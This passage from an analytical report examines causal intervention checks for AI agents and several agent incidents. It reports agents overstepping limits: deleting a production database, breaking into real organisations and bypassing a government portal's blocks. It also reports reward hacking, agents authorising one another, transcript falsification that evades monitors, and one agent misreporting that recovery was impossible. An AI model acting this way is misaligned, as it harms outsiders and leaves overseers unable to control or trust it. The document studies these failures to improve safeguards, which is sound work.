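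*Guardian Angels in the Wild* describes a check similar to Madapathi's simulation check, but its simulators are written by people rather than learned from data. The agent submits a complete plan for a device such as a self-driving car or an insulin pump, and a simulator tests the plan before any of it runs. If the plan is unsafe, the agent gets a limited number of attempts to repair it before the system hands control to a fail-safe.

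### Language models as their own causal checkers

If a language model could reason reliably about interventions, a separate causal model might be unnecessary. Researchers have tested this ability with questions whose answers follow from a stated causal model. CLadder, the 2023 benchmark that He and colleagues used, was difficult for the language models of its time but is easy for newer ones. CounterBench, a 2025 set of about 1,000 counterfactual questions, was harder, and most of the language models tested did little better than guessing.

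Training can improve this kind of reasoning. In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) had language models write structural causal models as small programs, adding one variable at a time. Running a program gives the correct answer to any question about an intervention or a counterfactual, so the researchers could produce as much training material as they wanted. Most of the variables had nonsense names, which kept the models from relying on prior knowledge. The trained models also improved on medical questions and on other groups' benchmarks, and they outperformed larger models from the same family that had not received this training.

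In all of these tests, and in Rovai's tests of Claude models as verifiers, the question comes with the correct causal model. A language model that can apply the back-door formula correctly will still conclude that the restart is beneficial if its input doesn't mention the two kinds of fault.

### What robust behaviour implies

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent that keeps making good decisions under a large enough set of interventions on its environment must have learned an approximate causal model. This follows because an observer could reconstruct the model from the agent's decisions.

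A small example shows how the reconstruction works. Suppose an agent guesses whether a fault is persistent or transient and scores a point if it is right. A disk error makes a fault persistent with probability p, which the observer does not know. The observer announces that a disk error will be forced with probability q, and that otherwise the fault will be made transient directly. The fault is then persistent with probability qp, so the best guess changes from "transient" to "persistent" when qp passes 0.5. If the agent switches at q = 0.625, then:

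p = 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8

The observer learns the effect of forcing a disk error just by seeing where the agent changes its guess. The proof uses many mixtures of this kind to recover the whole graph and its probabilities. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best possible, the recovered probabilities are slightly wrong, and weak causal links may be missing from the graph.

The theorem holds under these conditions:

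- The agent's decision does not influence the parts of the environment that determine its score.
- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves.
- The agent does well under every mixture of a broad class of interventions, and the observer knows its decisions for each one.
- The environment is not one of the very rare cases in which a variable's influence on the score cancels out exactly.

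The theorem doesn't cover the restart because it requires that the agent's decision not affect the environment, and restarting a service changes whether it recovers. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the theorem in 2025 to sequences of decisions that affect the environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a related result for agents that can reach many different goals in a fully observed environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends that result to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their surroundings.

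None of this shows that today's language models have the causal knowledge an intervention check needs. Nobody has shown that they meet the condition on interventions, and a high benchmark score covers only a few interventions. *General agents contain world models* also notes that its theorem establishes only that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, not how the agent uses it.

As Richens and Everitt note, the theorem implies that an agent can't reliably adapt to interventions if its training data leave the causal relations undetermined. The restart logs that omit the kind of fault leave them undetermined, so an agent trained on those logs would need the same extra assumptions or experiments as CIVeX.

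### The cost of combining language models with formal models

The oldest problem with neurosymbolic hybrids, which combine a language model with symbolic rules or models, is that somebody has to write the formal part and keep it up to date. Guan and colleagues reduced this work by having GPT-4 draft the preconditions and effects of 41 actions. A validator found the syntax errors, but people had to find factual errors such as missing effects. After GPT-4 made the corrections, a conventional planner used the formal model to solve 48 difficult tasks. People therefore reviewed the formal model once instead of inspecting every plan, though a live service would need another review after each major change.

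Such rules also cover a narrow range of agents. Hong and colleagues found general, verifiable rules in five benchmarks, all for agents with a fixed job and a short list of tools. An agent that can browse the web and run any command has too many possible actions for anyone to describe in advance. Operators can give agents narrower jobs, as Hong and colleagues recommend for companies that cannot tolerate serious mistakes.

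Errors also arise when translating text into formal statements. Astorga and colleagues had a small Qwen model convert a clinical stroke scale into a causal program. It succeeded in 52 of 100 attempts when it worked step by step and in 20 when it wrote the whole program at once. The scale states its rules explicitly, which incident reports seldom do.

Strict checks can also refuse good actions, and these refusals add up when an operator uses several checks. If five checks each wrongly refuse 5% of good actions, and their errors are independent, about 23% of good actions will fail at least one. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* tries to reduce this problem by having the verifier explain why a plan is unsafe, so that the language model can repair it. The results of Hong and colleagues suggest that even an ordinary error message helps. Explanations are less useful when the check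 refuses for lack of data, because rewording the plan does not supply the missing data.

### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

Every guarantee from such a system assumes that its formal model is correct. Kambhampati and colleagues say this of VAL, and Rovai's 5% limit also assumes a correct graph. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues propose using guarantees of this type to make much more powerful AI systems safe. Their approach has three parts: a world model that describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof or a bound on the risk. An intervention check has the same three parts on a small scale. In CIVeX, they are the committed graph, the thresholds and the lower confidence bound.

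Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof establishes facts about a model, while the dangers are in the physical world. He doubts that models and measurements of people, biology or machinery will soon be good enough to support strong guarantees. The restart check with the missing confounder illustrates his point, because a harmful action passed the check even though the calculation in the certificate was correct.

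Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the guarantee depends on the world model. They argue that people can inspect an explicit model, that a model can include uncertainty about itself, and that a bound on probability is often enough. This argument is more convincing for some systems than for others. A company can know exactly which tables in its database refer to one another, because software enforces those links, so a proof that a migration preserves them is very useful. The company would find it much harder to write down how its engineers decide when to restart a service.

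## Evidence from deployed agents

### Whether anyone uses intervention checks

There is no known published field trial or independent audit of an intervention check on a deployed language-model agent. The closest commercial product with "causal" in its name does something different.

causaLens' *Agentic AI reliability* previews a "Causal Verification Module" that the company is building for the agents it sells to regulated businesses. This is a vendor's account of its own product and contains no test results. Before an agent can finish a task, it has to state the facts it found, the company rule that those facts trigger, and the decision that follows. A program then reruns the rules and blocks the agent if the decision does not follow. The agent must also name a change in the facts that would have reversed the decision, and the program tests this by rerunning the rules with the changed fact.

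This is a rule check, and causaLens describes the verifier as "plain code with no model in it". Its counterfactuals test which facts the decision depends on, but they don't test the decision's effects. Suppose a company's policy is to restart a service after any transient fault that has lasted five minutes. The module could confirm that the fault was transient, that eight minutes had passed, and that a persistent fault would have led to a different decision, without detecting that the restart would do harm. causaLens also acknowledges that the module can't prove that a fact the agent gathered is true.

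causaLens' *Reliability is our secret sauce* states when the company lets an agent change a customer's systems: only if someone can write a test of the agent's output, such as whether a set of accounts balances. It is hard to write such a test for a restart, because a service that recovers afterwards might have recovered anyway. An effect estimate would be most useful for actions of this kind.

*Causely* (Dalal and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a causal layer for agents that keep online services running, a task close to the restart example, but it is a benchmark study. Microsoft's Narya estimated the effects of repairs on live servers, but no language model proposed the repairs.

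### Four failures

We have no record of deployed checks, so the best available evidence comes from agents that had no such check and failed. For each failure, we can ask what a causal model would have needed to contain to stop it. The organisations do not discuss this in their accounts, so the last column of the table and the sorting are inferences from the events they describe. A "belief" here is an expectation that an agent stated or that its actions implied.

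| Case | Main failure | What the model would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| Replit's coding agent deletes a production database, July 2025 | No authority, then a wrong belief about an effect | The production records and the ban on changes |
| Claude models break into three organisations during tests, 2026 | Wrong belief about which system they were acting on | Whether the target was real |
| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal, June 2026 | Correct belief about an effect, but no authority | The owner's permission |
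| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026 | Pursuit of an unwanted goal | Harm to outsiders |

An effect-estimation check can directly catch an agent's wrong belief about the stated outcome. It does not account for permissions, the limits of a test environment or harm to other people unless someone has included them as variables in the model and given them weight in the check's result.

We cannot tell from these four cases how common each kind of failure is. A break-in is a single event that people can report, but the harm is harder to see when an agent restarts a service too often and lowers the service's recovery rate by 10 percentage points. The operator may even believe the agent is helping.

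### The deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was building an application with an agent from Replit. Tom's Hardware reports that on the ninth day he discovered the agent had deleted a live company database without permission, during a freeze on code changes and other actions.

To predict the loss, a causal model needs only a variable for the production records and an arrow from the delete command to that variable. Whether the check blocks the command depends on what its designer chose to protect. An effect-estimation check would miss the lost records if its outcome were "the application passes its tests", while a simulation check with a safety condition on those records would reject the command. Neither check could enforce the freeze by predicting effects, because a freeze also forbids changes that would help.

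Replit chose a simpler remedy. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced in a post quoted by NDTV that the company was automatically separating development databases from production ones. Developers don't need to predict what an agent would do to production data if the agent cannot reach it.

The agent's wrong prediction about the effect of an action came after the deletion. According to Fortune (2025), it told Lemkin that restoring the database to an earlier state would not work, but he recovered the data himself. An intervention check would have missed this error because it tests only the actions an agent proposes, and the agent had ruled this one out. To catch such errors, an operator would have to run the check on rejected actions as well.

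### Real systems mistaken for simulated ones

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The tests asked a model to break into a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompt stated that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that supplied the test environment.

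In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. The model had written in its reasoning that on the real internet this would be an attack and "NOT okay", but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' date was in 2026. It had correctly predicted what the package would do in a real registry but mistook this registry for a simulated one.

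A causal model can represent this with a variable R that equals 1 if the registry is real. Suppose that publishing the package is certain to capture the flag, that the flag is worth 1 unit, and that attacking a real registry costs 1,000. The effect of publishing is then:

θ = 1 − 1,000 × P(R=1)

Publishing is worthwhile only if there is less than a 0.1% chance that the registry is real. The prompt in effect set that chance to zero. The people who wrote the prompt, who also thought the machines were offline, would probably have supplied the causal model too, so a separate verifier could easily have inherited their mistake.

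Only about 0.004% of the runs that Anthropic reviewed ended in a break-in, so a check that used this figure for P(R=1) would still have approved the package. The run itself provided better evidence. The model needed an email address to register an account, and it tried to obtain a phone number and the money to pay for one. Anthropic thinks these difficulties would have made a human participant realize that the registry was real.

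A causal graph represents the claim that a test environment is sealed by omitting any arrow from the agent's actions to outside systems. An operator can test this omission more easily than many others, by trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment before the run. Anthropic concludes that checking every path to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped, and that stating more clearly which systems were in scope might have prevented the incidents.

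Anthropic considers the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software around the model. That description fits Mythos 5 better than Claude Opus 4.7, which accounted for four of the six runs. In all four, Opus eventually recognised that the company it was attacking was real but carried on. In two, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. By then its mistake was about what it had permission to do. A variable for whether the target was real would have had the correct value but would not have settled whether the attack was permitted. A third, unreleased model had already broken in when it worked out that its target was real, and it then stopped.

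### Access that worked but that nobody had allowed

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI model was asked to find how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. According to an OpenAI statement reported in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model should have used published statistics. Instead, it found a way to run commands on a server that provides statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved internal files. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) acknowledges that its models were not authorized for this kind of access. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that the site's blocks had clearly told the agent "no".

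The agent's method gave it access to more data. If the stated outcome were "the agent obtains the statistics", an effect-estimation check would find a real benefit and approve the action. CIVeX might not test the action at all, because it approves read-only calls without a causal test, and a request to a statistics website looks read-only. Comparing the result with the prediction afterwards would not detect the problem either, since the commands did what the agent expected.

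The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor and the access unauthorised. An unauthorised action can do little harm, because authorisation depends on what the system's owner has agreed to, not on the action's consequences. The restart is the opposite case, because the operator allows it but it does damage.

A designer could add a variable that equals 1 when an action gets around a refusal by a system's owner, and require it to stay at 0, but could not determine its value from past outcomes. In a related incident, OpenAI's agents found an exposed key and used it to query a reporting system linked to the Victorian Department of Health. OpenAI said it was unclear to what extent that information should have been accessible, because this depends on the policies of the agency that runs the system. Once the agency states its policy, an ordinary software rule can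 often enforce it without a causal model.

A causal model would add something if a permitted call led to a forbidden result later. That happened at the Medicare portal, where instructions sent through the public interface made the server carry out commands. But to predict this, the model's author would have needed to know about the flaw. Services Australia, which is responsible for the portal, confirmed the flaw only on 15 September, five days after OpenAI emailed about it, according to government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

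Those documents also show that records of harm can be unreliable. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but the company's later statement lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might have gone unnoticed without the email. Before that email, a check that learned from the agency's incident records would have classified this action as harmless.

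### The same action with different justifications

*Same Action, Different Justification* (2026) tests whether a check can distinguish authorised from unauthorised actions when the actions themselves are identical. Each pair in its benchmark contains two irreversible calls with the same tool, target and parameters, but only one is linked by a verified chain of steps to a request from an authenticated user. For example, an agent might delete an old database because its user asked, or because a web page it was reading contained an instruction to do so.

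The study compares five defences on five families of pairs. Filters for forbidden keywords separated none of the pairs, because both calls in a pair contain the same words. A language model that saw the input and the action separated the pairs in the two families where the user's intention was visible, but scored 0% on the other three. Three stronger models also failed on the family where the check has to verify the chain itself, though the study ran that test only once. The authors conclude that these judges lacked the necessary input rather than the ability.

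Causal-Chain Authorization checks that the chain is intact, that the action matches the user's intention, and that it stays within the permitted scope. It separated every pair in the benchmark, with a typical delay of 0.1 milliseconds. Its developers built this controlled benchmark around the distinction the method makes, so the perfect score is stronger evidence that the method works as designed than that it would withstand real attacks. They also point out that an intact chain does not guarantee that its content is true. For example, if a user asks an agent to follow a ticket that someone has falsified, the chain could still be intact.

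"Causal" here refers to what led to the action, whereas an intervention check examines what the action will lead to. An effect check that receives the same action frame for both halves of a pair must return the same verdict. An intervention cuts the action off from all its causes, including the reason for it. This protects an effect estimate from confounding but discards the information that authorisation depends on.

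A check on the chain would not have stopped every incident either. Anthropic's testers had asked Claude to break into a system and had set no limits on where it could look, so the chain behind those attacks may well have passed the check.

### A goal nobody wanted

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Many agents took part even though their reasoning described the attack as outside their task. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.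 They spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, though they describe these agents as often unreliable.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the behaviour partly to reward hacking (earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend) and partly to persistence on tasks that seemed impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

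Most of the agents also misjudged the attack's effect. They already had the flag they needed, but thought the scorer would reject it unless they had obtained it in the intended way. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so breaking into Hugging Face did not raise their scores. An accurate effect-estimation check with the score as its outcome would have found no benefit and, with any utility threshold above 0, rejected the attack.

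That result would have been lucky, because the check might have approved the attack if the scorer had worked as the agents expected. The agents would have learned from the same causal model that they could submit the flag at once and receive credit for a task they had not solved. A better causal model makes an agent more effective at whatever the stated outcome rewards, so it protects outsiders only if the check counts harm to them.

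Even with such a variable, a check of one agent at a time could have missed the danger. According to OpenAI's technical report, one agent found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials and posted them on the message board, where other agents could pick them up. To predict the harm from that post, a model would have to include the other agents, which CIVeX's no-interference assumption rules out. A 5% limit on errors per proposal would also have offered little protection, because 700 agents were free to keep trying.

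The agents also gave one another permission to proceed. One paused because its task did not cover real systems outside the test, then continued when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A check on the chain of authorisation should have stopped it, since the message did not come from an authenticated user.

OpenAI's retrospective tests covered other safeguards. The company reports that its current system for monitoring the models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had improved this system with hindsight, so the test does not show how well it would detect a different kind of attack.

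A check that relies on an agent's transcript can also fail because the agent may falsify the transcript. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. In some cases, the agent made it appear that it had run a different command. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors use. To have the same protection, an intervention check's verifier would need to read each call at the point where the software executes it.
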